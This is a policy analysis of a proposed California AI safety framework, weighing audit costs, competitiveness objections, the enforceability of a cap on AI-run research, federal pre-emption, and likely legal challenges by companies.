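The cost of the plan depends on which companies it covers. The California governor's office says in its announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), that "all AI companies" must follow the minimum standards, while Wiblin and UA.News describe duties for large developers. If a year of independent checks cost $5 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of its revenue on them, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. SB 53's revenue threshold would avoid most of this disproportionate burden on smaller companies if the legislature kept it. Developers would also pay a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

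Companies might also object that California would slow them down while competitors elsewhere continued. The Trump administration makes a national version of this argument, saying that heavy regulation could help China. Wiblin replies that companies can't move all their researchers out of California within months, which is convincing for the next year or so but much less so for the next ten years. Wiblin also says that the state can regulate companies that do business there wherever they are based, but this wouldn't cover a foreign laboratory with no business in the state.

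The cap on AI-run research is the proposal most open to this objection, because it would limit something that companies expect to give them an advantage. It would also be hard to enforce. If the cap were 33% of a company's computing power and the company used 40%, it could report 30% by reclassifying a quarter of that research as product testing. Regulators would need a precise definition of AI research and access to records of what each group of chips was doing.

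Opponents could also try to have the federal government override California, which Congress can do by passing a law. Wiblin thinks the votes aren't there, but he supports the plan and bases this view partly on private conversations in Washington. President Trump can't cancel a state law by himself, although in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's approach or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A federal minimum would give companies some consistency but would still let states add stricter rules, which many supporters of pre-emption want to prevent.

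Companies could also go to court themselves. Wiblin expects them to argue that the plan violates free speech, regulates business outside California, or denies them a fair hearing before a shutdown. Companies could ask a court to suspend an order, which partly answers the last objection, but they could lose millions of dollars before a judge heard the case.

Anthropic has welcomed the report's approach to independent evaluation, and Wiblin notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for outside evaluators inside every leading company. The two companies may find it harder to agree on who chooses the evaluators and whether the state sees all the evaluators' findings.
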